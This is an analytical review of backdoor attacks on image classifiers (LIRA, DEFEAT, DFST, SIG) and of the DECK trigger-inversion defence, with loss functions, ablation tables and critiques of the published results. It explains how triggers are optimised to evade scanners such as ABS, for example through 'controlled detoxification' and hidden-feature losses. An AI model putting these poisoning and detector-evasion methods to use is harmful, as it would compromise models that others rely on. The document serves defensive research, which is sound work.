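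Here z_l is the set of feature maps at layer l, h_l is the auxiliary classifier attached there, and λ_l is the layer's weight. The loss is small when the auxiliary classifiers give nearly the same class scores to an image with and without the trigger. For a triggered picture of a ship, the auxiliary classifiers should still predict a ship even though the model outputs the target label.

The model can meet both requirements, even though it computes its final answer from the hidden features, because the loss compares only the auxiliary scores. The last block of a ResNet-34, one of the networks tested, has 512 feature maps, each of which is averaged to a single number. With ten classes, the auxiliary classifier turns these 512 numbers into ten scores. That leaves at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any score, and the model's own output layer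 can learn to respond to some of them. The features of triggered images are therefore close to those of clean images when measured by the auxiliary scores, but a defender who examined all 512 numbers might still be able to tell them apart.

*DEFEAT* also limits pixel changes less strictly than *LIRA*, because it penalizes changes above a threshold but doesn't forbid them. The reported image quality suggests that the trigger exceeds this threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was a Euclidean distance of 1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues report an average PSNR of 21.3 dB, which corresponds to a distance of about 4.8, unless they measured PSNR and the threshold on different scales.

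*DEFEAT* compares its attack with five others but gives no results for a version without the hidden-layer loss, so it is hard to say how much of the attack's performance against defences comes from that loss and how much from the optimised trigger.

### Training away the easy version of the trigger

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, directly examine whether the victim model has learned the trigger the attacker intended. Their attack, DFST, makes pictures look as if they were taken when the sun was low. The generator is a CycleGAN, which learns to convert pictures from one style to another without seeing the same scene in both styles.

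A CycleGAN trains two generators, one that adds the sunset style and one that removes it, along with a critic for each style. Its loss is

L = L_GAN(add) + L_GAN(remove) + α · L_cycle + β · L_identity

The two L_GAN terms reward pictures that the critics can't distinguish from real examples of the style. L_cycle penalises changes to a picture after it passes through both generators, which discourages them from altering its content. L_identity penalises a generator for changing a picture that already has the style it produces. The attacker trains the generators without using the victim model, then keeps the one that adds sunset light and uses it to poison the training data.

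With ordinary poisoning, the backdoor worked, but the model had learned to detect a purple tint rather than a sunset. The generated pictures were slightly purple, and a plain purple colour filter also triggered the backdoor. The model could fit the training data by learning only the tint. A defender can easily reconstruct such a simple cue.

Cheng and colleagues remove such cues through "controlled detoxification". They first compare each neuron's activation on clean images with its activation on the same images with the trigger added. They count a neuron as compromised if the trigger raises its activation by a large amount relative to both its clean value and the highest activation in its layer.

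They then train a second image-altering network, the feature injector J, to find out what a compromised neuron n responds to. It minimises

−w₁ · a_n(J(x)) + w₂ · D(x, J(x)) − w₃ · SSIM(x, J(x)) + w₄ · ℓ(f(J(x)), y_t)

where a_n is the activation of the compromised neuron and D is the change in the other neurons. The injector thus looks for an alteration that strongly activates this neuron, leaves the rest of the network and the picture's structure mostly as they were, and still produces the target label. In the first round it produced something like the purple filter.

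The attacker gives the injector's pictures their correct labels, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. The cycle then repeats with whatever the model has learned instead. It ends when the injector can no longer find a working alteration or the computing budget runs out.

The relabelled pictures push the backdoor into deeper features. After the first round, purple pictures appear in the training data with both the target label and correct labels, so the tint no longer predicts the target label. The sunset pictures all still have the target label, and the model can keep its error on them low only by using a property the injector failed to copy. Early layers respond to colours and edges in small areas, which an injector can easily reproduce. Later layers combine many such signals, and a cue spread over several late neurons is much harder to recreate by driving one neuron at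 a time.

Measurements inside the models are consistent with this explanation. In a VGG network trained on traffic signs, the number of compromised neurons fell from round to round, especially in the early layers. The number of those neurons from which the injector could reconstruct a working trigger fell even faster. Cheng and colleagues say that the other models they examined behaved similarly. ABS is a scanner that searches for single neurons able to change the prediction. It flagged five of nine models before detoxification and none afterwards, according to the appendix of the 2020 preprint of the DFST paper.

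The scanner result is weaker evidence than it appears. ABS missed four of the nine models even before detoxification. It also reconstructs triggers from individual neurons, much as the injector does, so detoxification trains the model against a method very similar to the scanner's. The injector's capacity limits what detoxification can remove, so a defender with a more powerful network might still find a usable cue.

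Detoxification also may not remove the CycleGAN's own mark, because only pictures with the target label contain it. As with the autoencoders, adding correctly labelled pictures that have the mark but not the sunset style would help separate the mark from the style.

### How well the backdoors work

The table shows results for attacks with a single target label. The DFST figures are from before detoxification, which changed them only slightly.

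| Attack | Victim model | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 94.65% | 99.84% | 99.27% |
| Doan and colleagues | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 99.98% | 92.25% | 99.01% | 98.26% |
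| Cheng and colleagues | ResNet-32 | 98.5% | 92.2% | 99.9% | 96.9% |

These differences are too small to rank the attacks, particularly as the networks differ and Cheng and colleagues used only 200 test images per model. DFST did worse on harder data. On faces, it succeeded 85.2% of the time with one network and 92.0% with another, and clean accuracy fell by about 2.5 points with both.

Nguyen and Tran, as well as Doan and colleagues, also tried giving each class a different target, so that a triggered image of class 3 gets label 4. On CIFAR-10, success fell to 93.16% for the Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor and 94% for *LIRA*. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, *LIRA* succeeded only 59% of the time. This is close to its clean accuracy of 58%, probably because the model has to recognise the original class before it can output the next label.

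### The attacker has to supply the model

All four attacks work only if someone uses a model that the attacker trained. *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) presents a more recent attack that alters only data. It reports its results for *LIRA* separately because the usual idea of a poisoning rate doesn't apply when the attacker controls the training.

A user who buys a trained model may be able to detect tampering by repeating the outsourced training, as *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes. This requires the original data and training procedure, which someone who downloads a finished model from a public repository may not have.

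Joint training also ties the generator to one classifier. Doan and colleagues consider it an advantage to optimise the trigger for a specific model, but a different model has not been trained to respond to such small changes. If the user discards the weights and trains a new network on clean data, the attacker has to start again. The DFST generator is less restricted because its training, which takes about five hours, does not involve the victim model. The attacker still has to repeat detoxification for each new model, which takes 1 to 2.5 hours.

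An attacker may no longer need to control the training to get a faint, optimised trigger. Wang, Li and Wong train their generator against a classifier of their own and then poison someone else's data. Their trigger can change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels, about three times the limit in *LIRA*'s main experiments. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on four datasets. At the same poisoning rate, the hidden-string attack of Li and colleagues succeeded 48.3% of the time on CIFAR-10.

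## How does a change to an image's features become a natural-looking trigger?

DECK, the generator that Tao and colleagues built for defence, starts with a finished classifier and searches for a pervasive trigger that the classifier already responds to. Attackers usually work in the opposite order, choosing a trigger and then training a model to respond to it. The defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so DECK's single design must be able to imitate many kinds, including the light of a low sun, photo filters, stripes and slight bending of the picture.

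DECK tends to produce pictures of the same objects in different colours, partly because of how convolutions work and partly because the search penalises pictures that differ too much from the original.

### From a clean picture to the target label

A picture x passes through five parts. The first is a normalisation layer, which adjusts the red, green and blue channels separately:

x′ = σ_b · (x − μ_x) / σ_x + μ_b

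Here μ_x and σ_x are the mean and standard deviation of one channel in this picture, and μ_b and σ_b are their new values, which are the same for every picture. Tao and colleagues added this layer because a change that suits a picture with a mean red value of 10 could push one with a mean of 200 past the maximum of 255.

An encoder, a transformation layer and a decoder come next, and the decoder outputs the altered picture x̂. The subject model, which is the classifier under examination, then assigns x̂ a label. This model may or may not contain a planted backdoor.

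| Part | What it does | Does the search change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation layer | Gives every picture the same colour statistics | Yes |
| Encoder | Turns the picture into 64 feature maps | No, it comes from a network already trained on ImageNet |
| Transformation layer | Alters the feature maps | Yes |
| Decoder | Turns the altered maps into a picture | No, it is trained once on ImageNet |
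| Subject model | Labels the picture | No |

The search runs a set of clean pictures through all five parts, measures how far the results are from what the defender wants, and uses the gradients to adjust the normalisation and transformation layers. The pictures can come from one class or from many. When the search ends, the two adjusted layers work on new pictures without further optimisation, whereas an ordinary adversarial example needs a separate search for each picture.

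A fixed ImageNet encoder allows the same decoder to work for all subject models. If the encoder were the subject model's own early layers, each new subject model would need its own decoder, and training one takes the original training data and a lot of computing time. Tao and colleagues also considered searching for changes directly in the pixels, but concluded that this could not express triggers such as DFST's low-sun lighting, which depend on more abstract features.

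DECK takes its features from the encoder's first pooling layer, where they describe the colour and texture of small areas. Chen's semantic-feature attack instead alters only the last high-level layer, to avoid visible changes to the image. DECK allows visible colour changes as long as the image's content is preserved.

Some of that colour change is unavoidable. Adding c to every pixel of a picture also raises its mean by c, and the normalisation layer removes this increase when it subtracts the mean. A photograph and a uniformly brighter copy therefore enter the encoder as the same picture, provided no pixel has reached the maximum value. The later parts can't restore the original brightness because they receive no information about it.

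### Why the change follows the picture

The transformation layer is a convolution, which replaces each value in a feature map with a weighted sum of that value and its neighbours. Tao and colleagues use a 2 × 2 example to show what this does to the pixels. Number the pixels x₀ and x₁ in the top row and x₂ and x₃ in the bottom row. The encoder is a single convolution with weights w₀ to w₃, which multiply a pixel, the one to its right, the one below it and the one diagonally below to the right. Anything outside the block counts as zero, so the features are

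a₀ = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

a₁ = w₀x₁ + w₂x₃

a₂ = w₀x₂ + w₁x₃

a₃ = w₀x₃

Suppose a trigger changes each pixel x_i by δ_i. We want to find the δ_i that have the same effect as applying a second convolution U, with weights u₀ to u₃, to the clean features.

The bottom-right corner is the easiest place to start. There, U turns a₃ into u₀w₀x₃, while the changed pixel would have the feature w₀(x₃ + δ₃). Setting these equal and dividing by w₀, which must not be zero, gives

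δ₃ = (u₀ − 1)x₃

For the top-right corner, the same comparison gives

u₀(w₀x₁ + w₂x₃) + u₂w₀x₃ = w₀(x₁ + δ₁) + w₂(x₃ + δ₃)

Since x₃ + δ₃ equals u₀x₃, the terms with w₂ cancel, which leaves

δ₁ = (u₀ − 1)x₁ + u₂x₃

The other two corners work out the same way:

δ₂ = (u₀ − 1)x₂ + u₁x₃

δ₀ = (u₀ − 1)x₀ + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃

Each pixel's value changes by (u₀ − 1) times itself plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. The encoder's weights don't affect this change because two such convolutions can be applied in either order, so applying U to the features gives the same result as applying U to the picture and then encoding it.

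If four pixels have values of 200, 100, 100 and 50, and u₀ = 1.1, u₁ = 0.05 and the other two weights are zero, the pixels increase by 25, 10, 12.5 and 5. If the picture were half as bright, each increase would be half as large. If u₀ is 1 and the other weights are zero, the pixels don't change.

The trigger is therefore input-specific even though U is the same for every picture, and it follows each picture's content. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so they change by about the same amount and the patch stays smooth. Where a roof meets the sky, the pixel values differ sharply and so do the changes, which keeps the outline in place. Many photo filters have a similar effect, and people are used to seeing it. A yellow square, by comparison, adds edges that don't belong to anything in the scene.

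### How far the derivation reaches

The equations cover shifts in position as well as colour filters. If u₁ is 1 and the other weights are zero, every pixel takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, which shifts the picture by one pixel. A different small shift in each part of the picture would bend it slightly. WaNet, another attack that Tao and colleagues want to imitate, makes its trigger this way.

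But the equations can't produce a fixed pattern, such as stripes. If every pixel is zero, every δ is also zero whatever the values of U, so a black picture stays black, whereas adding stripes would change it. The equations can produce only part of the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues, which changes the picture x by α(k − x), where k is the cartoon. Setting u₀ to 1 − α produces the −αx part, but no choice of U produces αk, because the cartoon doesn't depend on the picture.

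The full generator is less limited, because its normalisation layer can brighten a dark picture. Networks also usually add constants, called biases, after their convolutions. Both act the same way at every position, but a stripe needs a change that depends on where the pixel is. On an evenly grey picture, for example, a single convolution with a bias gives nearly the same result everywhere except near the edges.

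Tao and colleagues also leave out activation functions, the steps between convolutions that make a network non-linear. A common one replaces negative values with zero. With this step in the encoder, applying U before encoding no longer gives the same result as applying it after. The change still behaves like a weighted sum wherever the same set of values is kept rather than replaced with zero, but the weights may differ between the sky and the roof. This probably lets the generator make more varied changes, and it means nobody can read the trigger directly from U.

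The number of feature maps can also make the finished picture's features differ from those the transformation layer produced. In the example, each pixel has one feature, and every altered set of features belongs to some altered picture. A real 2 × 2 block of colour pixels has 12 values. If the first pooling layer halves the picture's width and height, the encoder describes that block with 64 values, and most combinations of 64 values don't belong to any picture. The decoder still has to output a picture for these combinations, so the encoder may compute different features from it.

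The derivation is best read as an explanation of why changes made by a convolution tend to look like part of the photograph. Experiments are needed to determine whether DECK can imitate a given attack, and Tao and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that they then test.

### Different kernels for different areas

The Toaster filter, named after a filter on Instagram, turns the middle of a picture dark orange and lightens the surrounding areas. An ordinary convolution uses the same weights, or kernel, at every position, so when Tao and colleagues tried to reproduce the filter with one, the colour changed evenly across the picture and the orange centre was missing.

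Their solution, regional transformation, divides the feature maps into a grid of z × z regions and gives each its own kernels:

r_ij = U_ij ⊗ a′_ij

Here a′_ij is the part of the feature maps in row i and column j of the grid, U_ij is the set of kernels for that region, and ⊗ is convolution. The transformed regions go back into their original places before decoding. With this change, the generated pictures had an orange middle and lighter surroundings, like those from the real filter.

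Regional transformation also partly solves the problem of fixed patterns. Suppose the kernel weights add up to 1.2 in one region and 0.9 in the next. In the linear example, an evenly grey picture would become 20% brighter in the first region and 10% darker in the second. The same light and dark areas would appear in any picture that isn't black, although their strength would depend on the picture's original brightness.

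The extra freedom requires many more weights. Each of the 64 output maps draws on all 64 input maps, so a region has 4,096 kernels. With 3 × 3 kernels, each region would have 36,864 weights, and a grid of four regions would have 147,456. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values. Many different settings of a layer this large can produce the target label, so the search needs a way to select those that leave the picture looking natural.

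### What each loss term prevents

The search minimises five losses:

L = L_CE + α(λ₀L_content + λ₁L_SSIM + λ₂L_smooth + L_norm)

L_CE, the cross-entropy between the subject model's output and the target label, is the only term that drives misclassification. The other four preserve image quality, and the fixed weights λ bring them to a similar scale. The search adjusts α as it runs to balance attack success against image quality.

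The content loss compares the encoder's features for the original picture with those for the finished one:

L_content = MSE(f(x), f(x̂))

In this formula, f is the encoder. The loss discourages changes to the textures and shapes that make a fish recognisable. It also helps reduce the mismatch between altered features and real pictures, because the encoder processes the picture that the decoder produced.

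The SSIM loss compares the two pictures directly. It suits this task better than the mean squared error of the pixels because a new colour tone can change every pixel a lot while leaving the pattern of light and dark intact. The published formula, L_SSIM = SSIM(x, x̂), can't be right as a loss to minimise. SSIM is highest, at 1, when the pictures are identical, so minimising it would make them less alike. The term has to be a dissimilarity, such as 1 − SSIM. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which describes the ABS scanner and shares three authors with the DECK paper, subtracts SSIM from its loss, so the missing minus sign is probably a misprint.

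The smoothness loss compares each pixel of the finished picture with the average of its neighbourhood:

L_smooth = MSE(x̂, AvgPool(x̂))

The smoothness loss prevents isolated specks and other abrupt changes, and it may also soften the seams between regions. But its formula doesn't include the original picture. Even a perfect copy of a photograph of grass would have a high loss, because grass is full of fine detail. Too much weight on this term would therefore blur the picture.

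The last term, L_norm, applies to μ_b and σ_b, the colour statistics that the normalisation layer gives to every picture. It adds up how far they are from the averages over all the pictures in the search, and divides by the number of channels. Without it, the search could turn every picture deep orange if the subject model associated orange with the target label. But the term draws colours towards those of an average picture, not each picture's own, so even if it reached zero, a snow scene would come out darker and a night scene lighter.

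### Removing the loss terms one at a time

Tao and colleagues measured the importance of each protective term by leaving it out and using the generated pictures to harden the subject model, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Hardening here means training the model to give the generated pictures their correct labels. They then measured how much the class distance had grown, rather than scoring the pictures themselves. Class distance is how large a change is needed to move most images of one class into another, so a bigger increase means that triggers have become harder to find.

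| Version of the generator | Increase in class distance |
|---|---|
| All loss terms | 52.66% |
| Without the smoothness loss | 47.54% |
| Without the content loss | 46.48% |
| Without the colour-statistics loss | 32.38% |
| Without the SSIM loss | 27.91% |

Clean accuracy was between 90.1% and 90.4% in all five cases, so none of the terms made much difference to it.

The SSIM loss mattered most. Tao and colleagues explain that without it, the generated pictures can be so unlike normal ones that the model doesn't learn the right features from them. The colour-statistics loss was nearly as important. The content loss mattered less, perhaps because the SSIM loss, which was still in place, does much the same job. Removing both would show how much they overlap.

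The drops of five or six points for content and smoothness are harder to interpret because they come from a single network and dataset, and the results include no measure of how much the increase varies when the same hardening is repeated. The experiment also doesn't show which terms make the pictures look natural to people. A generator without the smoothness loss might produce visibly speckled pictures that are still nearly as useful for hardening.

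The ablation doesn't test a single kernel for the whole image, so the case for regional transformation rests on two examples, the Toaster filter and a trigger that the 2 × 2 derivation can't reproduce.

### Imitating a striped trigger

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, introduced the attack known as SIG, which adds faint vertical stripes to a picture. The change at row i and column j is

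v(i, j) = Δ · sin(2πjf / m)

where m is the width of the picture, f is the number of times the pattern repeats across it and Δ is its strength. The stripes are the same in every picture. Unlike most backdoor attacks, SIG leaves the training labels correct. The attacker adds stripes only to pictures that already belong to the target class, and the model comes to treat the stripes as a sign of that class.

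Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with these stripes, then ran DECK and the older ABS method on the model. Each method had to find a trigger by optimisation, a process called trigger inversion. The team compared the resulting images with the actual poisoned ones.

| Method | Attack success rate of the inverted trigger | Mean squared error from the true poisoned pictures |
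|---|---|---|
| ABS | 39% | 1,480 |
| DECK | 97% | 1,073 |

They conclude that DECK simulates pervasive backdoors better than ABS. It does better on both measures, but an error of 1,073 is very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the typical error is about 33 levels, and the PSNR is 17.8 dB. (The values can't run from 0 to 1, because a mean squared error on that scale could never exceed 1.)

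The stripes are much fainter than that. Tao and colleagues set their strength, Δ, to 20, and the average square of a sine wave is half the square of its strength, so adding the stripes changes a picture by a mean squared error of about 200. By this measure, a clean picture is roughly five times closer to its striped copy than DECK's imitation is, so leaving the picture unchanged would have imitated SIG much better.

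The error could be large even if the stripes were perfect, because a strong colour shift would also take the picture far from the true one, and DECK's normalisation layer and decoder both alter the picture before any trigger is added. To check for stripes, one could subtract the clean picture from the imitation and see whether the difference rises and falls six times across the width, as the stripes did in this experiment. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because six repeats across 32 pixels make 12 alternating light and dark bands, each less than three pixels wide, and a handful of large regions could not follow bands that narrow.

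A 97% success rate also does not prove that DECK found the planted backdoor. In a separate experiment, the same generator succeeded about 80% of the time on a ResNet-20 trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, so much of its success on the poisoned model could come from weaknesses that the stripes did not create. The best control would be to train a second network on the same data without stripes, run the search with the same target label, and compare the two success rates.

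ABS was also at a disadvantage in this test. For triggers that aren't patches, it uses a single layer to combine each picture with local maximums, minimums and averages of its pixels. Liu and colleagues say that this covers only simple cases, such as Instagram filters. A black picture stays black under ABS too, since its maximums, minimums and averages are all zero. The ABS search also works through one suspicious neuron at a time, whereas DECK directly rewards the target label. The gap between 39% and 97% therefore can't be credited to regional transformation alone.

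### The same effect does not mean the same trigger

In another test by Tao and colleagues, the real stripes succeeded 93.3% of the time on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. If that was the same model, DECK's imitation worked slightly better than the original. This can happen because training makes a model respond to a trigger but doesn't make that trigger the one it responds to most.

Barni and colleagues had already seen this in a simpler form. In one experiment on handwritten digits, they added a faint brightness ramp of strength 30 to 30% of the training images of the digit 7. At test time, a ramp of the same strength made the model classify other digits as 7 49% of the time. A ramp of strength 80, which was not used in training, did so 87% of the time.

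More recent work goes beyond stronger versions of the same pattern. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for "alternative triggers", which look different from the original but produce the same label. They first calculate the average features of pictures with the original trigger and subtract the average features of the same pictures without it. The result, d, is the direction in which the trigger moves the features. Then they search for small pixel changes that maximise

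−ℓ(f(x), y_t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

Here f is the whole model, φ(x) gives its features for the altered picture x, and β sets how much weight the direction d gets. The first part rewards the target label, and the second rewards features that lie further along d. In tests on three datasets and four attacks, including the Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor of Nguyen and Tran, alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing.

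Abad and colleagues argue that two triggers can differ in their pixels without differing in the model's features. This matters for input-specific triggers because their designers usually judge uniqueness by the pixels. Even if every picture has its own trigger, all the triggers may cause the same change in the model's features, and a very different picture could also cause that change.

It is hard to tell an alternative trigger from an ordinary adversarial example. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all features that the model assigns to the target label, including those of genuine pictures of that class. They use the direction d to separate changes that exploit the backdoor from those that don't. But they find that moving along d mainly raises the target label's score, so a change that raises this score for some other reason may line up with d too. Their search runs separately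 for each picture, as a search for an adversarial example would, while DECK has to find one rule that works on many pictures.

An inverted trigger that resembles the attacker's only in its effect may still help a defender train the model to resist triggered pictures, but it is poor evidence of what the attacker did. A defender who filtered incoming pictures for the colour tones in DECK's imitation could let the original stripes through.

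## What do decoding and upsampling lose?

DECK's imitation of the striped pictures was further from them than the clean pictures were. Part of that error may come from encoding and decoding rather than from the search for a trigger. Every picture DECK produces has been through an encoder and a decoder, and a decoder can't restore details that the features no longer contain. Losing those details makes the picture look less natural. The decoder also limits the triggers a generator can produce, because a trigger can't contain a pattern of neighbouring pixels that the decoder can't produce.

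### Different pictures can have the same features

Encoders often shrink their feature maps with max-pooling, which replaces each 2 × 2 block with its largest value. This discards the three smaller values and the position of the largest. For example, a block containing 5, 4, 4 and 4 and a block containing 5, 0, 0 and 0 both become 5, whichever corner the 5 is in.

Before pooling, the features may be enough to recover the pixels exactly. In the 2 × 2 example that Tao and colleagues use, a convolution with weights w₀ to w₃ turns the pixels x₀ to x₃ into four features, y₀ to y₃. Solving for the pixels, starting from the bottom-right corner, gives

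x₃ = y₃ / w₀

x₂ = y₂ / w₀ − (w₁ / w₀²) · y₃

x₁ = y₁ / w₀ − (w₂ / w₀²) · y₃

x₀ = y₀ / w₀ − (w₁ / w₀²) · y₁ − (w₂ / w₀²) · y₂ − ((w₀w₃ − 2w₁w₂) / w₀³) · y₃

The published equations mistakenly square w₁ or w₂ in three of these terms. For example, if w₀ = 1, w₂ = 2 and x₁ = x₃ = 1, then y₁ = 3 and y₃ = 1. The formula above correctly gives x₁ = 3 − 2 = 1, while the published one gives 3 − 4 = −1.

Recovering all four pixels takes all four features. Pooling keeps only the largest feature, and many sets of pixels could have produced it.

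However, an encoder produces many maps, which together can make up for much of what each one loses. Even after pooling, DECK's 64 maps probably contain more values than the picture, so they may well determine it almost completely. Other networks keep fewer values than the picture has. For example, AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, moves its first kernels four pixels at a time and then pools, which leaves 96 values for an 8 × 8 block that started with 192.

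Classifiers also discard information that isn't needed to identify the class. A cat is still a cat if it moves slightly or the light changes, so good features for recognising cats change little in either case. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) uses this property to study networks by searching for pictures that differ from a given one but have the same features.

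### Why the missing detail becomes blur

A decoder has to output one picture even when many would fit the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, worked out which picture a decoder should choose if training minimises the squared error. For features φ₀, the best output is

f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

This is the average of all natural pictures with those features, weighted by how likely each one is.

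Suppose the features show that an edge runs between two neighbouring pixels, but not which side is light. The pixels are equally likely to be 200 and 50 or 50 and 200. If the decoder picks one of these pairs, it is right half the time and off by 150 at both pixels the other half, for a mean squared error of 11,250. If it outputs 125 for both pixels, it is always off by 75, and the error is only 5,625. The decoder therefore learns to output an even grey of 125, although neither possible picture contains that value. Averaging like this across a whole picture makes it look blurred.

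Dosovitskiy and Brox saw the same effect with colour. They computed features from black-and-white pictures and trained networks to rebuild the colour originals. The networks often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, since their colours don't vary much. When a network could not predict a colour, as in some pictures of people, it left the area grey.

They then trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. Pictures rebuilt from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals, but the deeper the layer, the more fine detail was lost. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, where every unit draws on the whole picture. The decoders still recovered rough colours and positions from the final layer.

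For comparison, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders with the same architecture, training the encoder as well as the decoder. These rebuilt pictures almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer, so much of the loss at that depth came from training AlexNet to classify rather than from the size of its layers. But even the autoencoders did badly with the first layer, which they attributed to that layer's four-pixel steps and pooling. The error fell considerably when they removed the large steps.

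Features can also be turned into a picture by searching for one whose features match them. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared their decoders with an earlier search method by Mahendran and Vedaldi. The search produced sharper pictures, but those from the higher layers had the wrong colours and had objects in the wrong places. It also took about 6 seconds per picture, while a decoder took 5 milliseconds.

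A trigger generator must produce a picture that is close to the original and also has the altered features, so Chen's loss compares both pixels and features. DECK's decoder, by contrast, is trained only on the squared error for ordinary ImageNet photographs with unaltered features. Its training therefore doesn't determine how it decodes altered features that no photograph has.

### Four ways to enlarge a feature map

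To get back to a full-size picture, the decoder must turn each pooled value into a 2 × 2 block again. It first fills the block, then applies a transposed convolution, in which each value spreads over its own position and nearby ones according to a kernel. Tao and colleagues compare four ways to fill the block:

- SWWAE, named after the stacked what-where autoencoder, remembers where the largest value was before pooling. It puts the pooled value back there and fills the rest with zeros.
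- Zero filling always puts the value in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Dosovitskiy and Brox used this method.
- Nearest-neighbour copying puts the value in all four positions.
- DECK's own method puts the value in the top-left corner and random numbers in the other three. The numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a spread learned from the encoder's activations.

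This example uses a pooled value of 5. The kernel multiplies each value by 0.5 for its own position, 0.2 for the position to its right, 0.3 for the one below and 0.1 for the one diagonally below. The random numbers for the last method are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2. The table lists each block in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, and leaves out contributions from neighbouring blocks.

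| Method | Filled block | Decoded values |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered position (top right in this case) | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 2.5, 0, 1.5 |
| Zero filling | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Copying | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.0, 5.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 5, 0.4, −0.6, 0.2 | 2.5, 1.2, 1.2, 0.6 |

For instance, the bottom-right value in the last row is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

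With zero filling, the bottom-left value is always 1.5 times the top-right value. Doubling the pooled value to 10 would double all four decoded values and leave this ratio unchanged. With copying, the ratio is always 4.0 to 3.5. Both ratios depend only on the kernel, which is the same for every picture, whereas the ratio between two pixels in a photograph can be anything. With noise, the ratio is 1 in this example, but different random numbers or a different pooled value would change it. Tao and colleagues conclude that noise makes the decoded values more expressive.

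The fixed ratios restrict a full decoder less, because each decoded value normally combines many feature maps, each with its own kernel. If a second map's kernel favoured the top-right corner, the ratio in the combined result would depend on how strong each map was, which varies from picture to picture.

In a larger map, copying doesn't keep the ratios fixed even with a single kernel, because values spread into the blocks on their right and below. Suppose every value in the map is 5. Each decoded value away from the edge receives all four contributions, so it equals 5 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 5.5. The values in the table are uneven only because that block has no neighbours. With zero filling and a 2 × 2 kernel, nothing spreads into other blocks, so the ratios stay fixed across the map.

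### Remembered positions and changed features

Remembering where each largest value was works well for ordinary pictures because it restores some of what pooling lost. If the largest value was in the top-right corner of the pooling window, an edge or a spot of texture was probably there, and the decoder can put it back there. Tao and colleagues say this method often reproduces ordinary pictures with high fidelity.

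DECK changes the features between encoding and decoding, but the saved positions still come from the clean picture. Suppose a trigger would shift a line slightly to the right, moving the largest value in a block from the left half to the right half. The transformation layer can change the size of the pooled value, but SWWAE will still put it on the left. The decoded picture therefore has new values in the old positions, and fine detail that should have moved stays where it was.

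### Testing the four decoders

Tao and colleagues compared the methods on a VGG13 network backdoored with DFST, the low-sun attack, using traffic signs. They fed the network a genuine DFST picture and the pictures DECK generated with each decoder, then looked at two feature maps from a late layer. The noise decoder's maps looked very similar to the genuine picture's. Zero filling and copying produced maps that resembled each other but not the genuine ones, and remembered positions didn't reproduce the genuine maps either. The comparison is visual and covers only two maps from one network, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't measure how often it holds.

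Their main numerical test repeats the hardening experiment, again with a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, but changes the decoder or the encoder layer instead of the loss terms.

| Version of the generator | Increase in class distance | Clean accuracy after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.66% | 90.31% |
| Zero filling | 36.30% | 89.83% |
| Remembered positions | 4.63% | 90.97% |
| Copying | 3.52% | 90.32% |
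| Second pooling layer instead of the first | 10.34% | 90.81% |

The best existing decoder, zero filling, fell 16.36 percentage points short of the noise decoder. Copying and remembered positions gave almost no benefit. MOTH, an older hardening method designed for patch triggers, increased the same network's class distance by 14.04%, so DECK with either copying or remembered positions would be worse than the method it was meant to improve on.

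Fixed ratios can't fully explain these results, because Tao and colleagues make that objection to both zero filling and copying, yet zero filling did ten times better. One possible reason is that copying is more restrictive. Copying a value into four positions and then applying a 2 × 2 kernel gives the same result as zero filling with a suitable 3 × 3 kernel, so a decoder that uses zero filling can learn to copy if that helps. A decoder that copies has a built-in bias toward smooth output and may be unable to produce the fine texture that some triggers need.

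Taking features from the second pooling layer also gave worse results. Tao and colleagues explain that the decoder then has to upsample more, which adds more errors. This fits the AlexNet results, where fine detail disappeared layer by layer. Deeper features might describe more abstract triggers, but any benefit was apparently smaller than the harm from the extra decoding errors.

The test may also favor the noise decoder. The original classifier has the same class distance, 22.62, in every comparison, which suggests that Tao and colleagues measured all the hardened models with the standard DECK generator. If so, the model hardened with the noise decoder was tested on triggers from the decoder it had trained against, while the others were tested on triggers from an unfamiliar one. The choice of measure can matter a lot, since the standard hardened model's class distance grew by 20.42% rather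 than 52.66% when the researchers measured it with photo filters. They don't report the filter measure for the other decoders.

### Noise adds variety but no information

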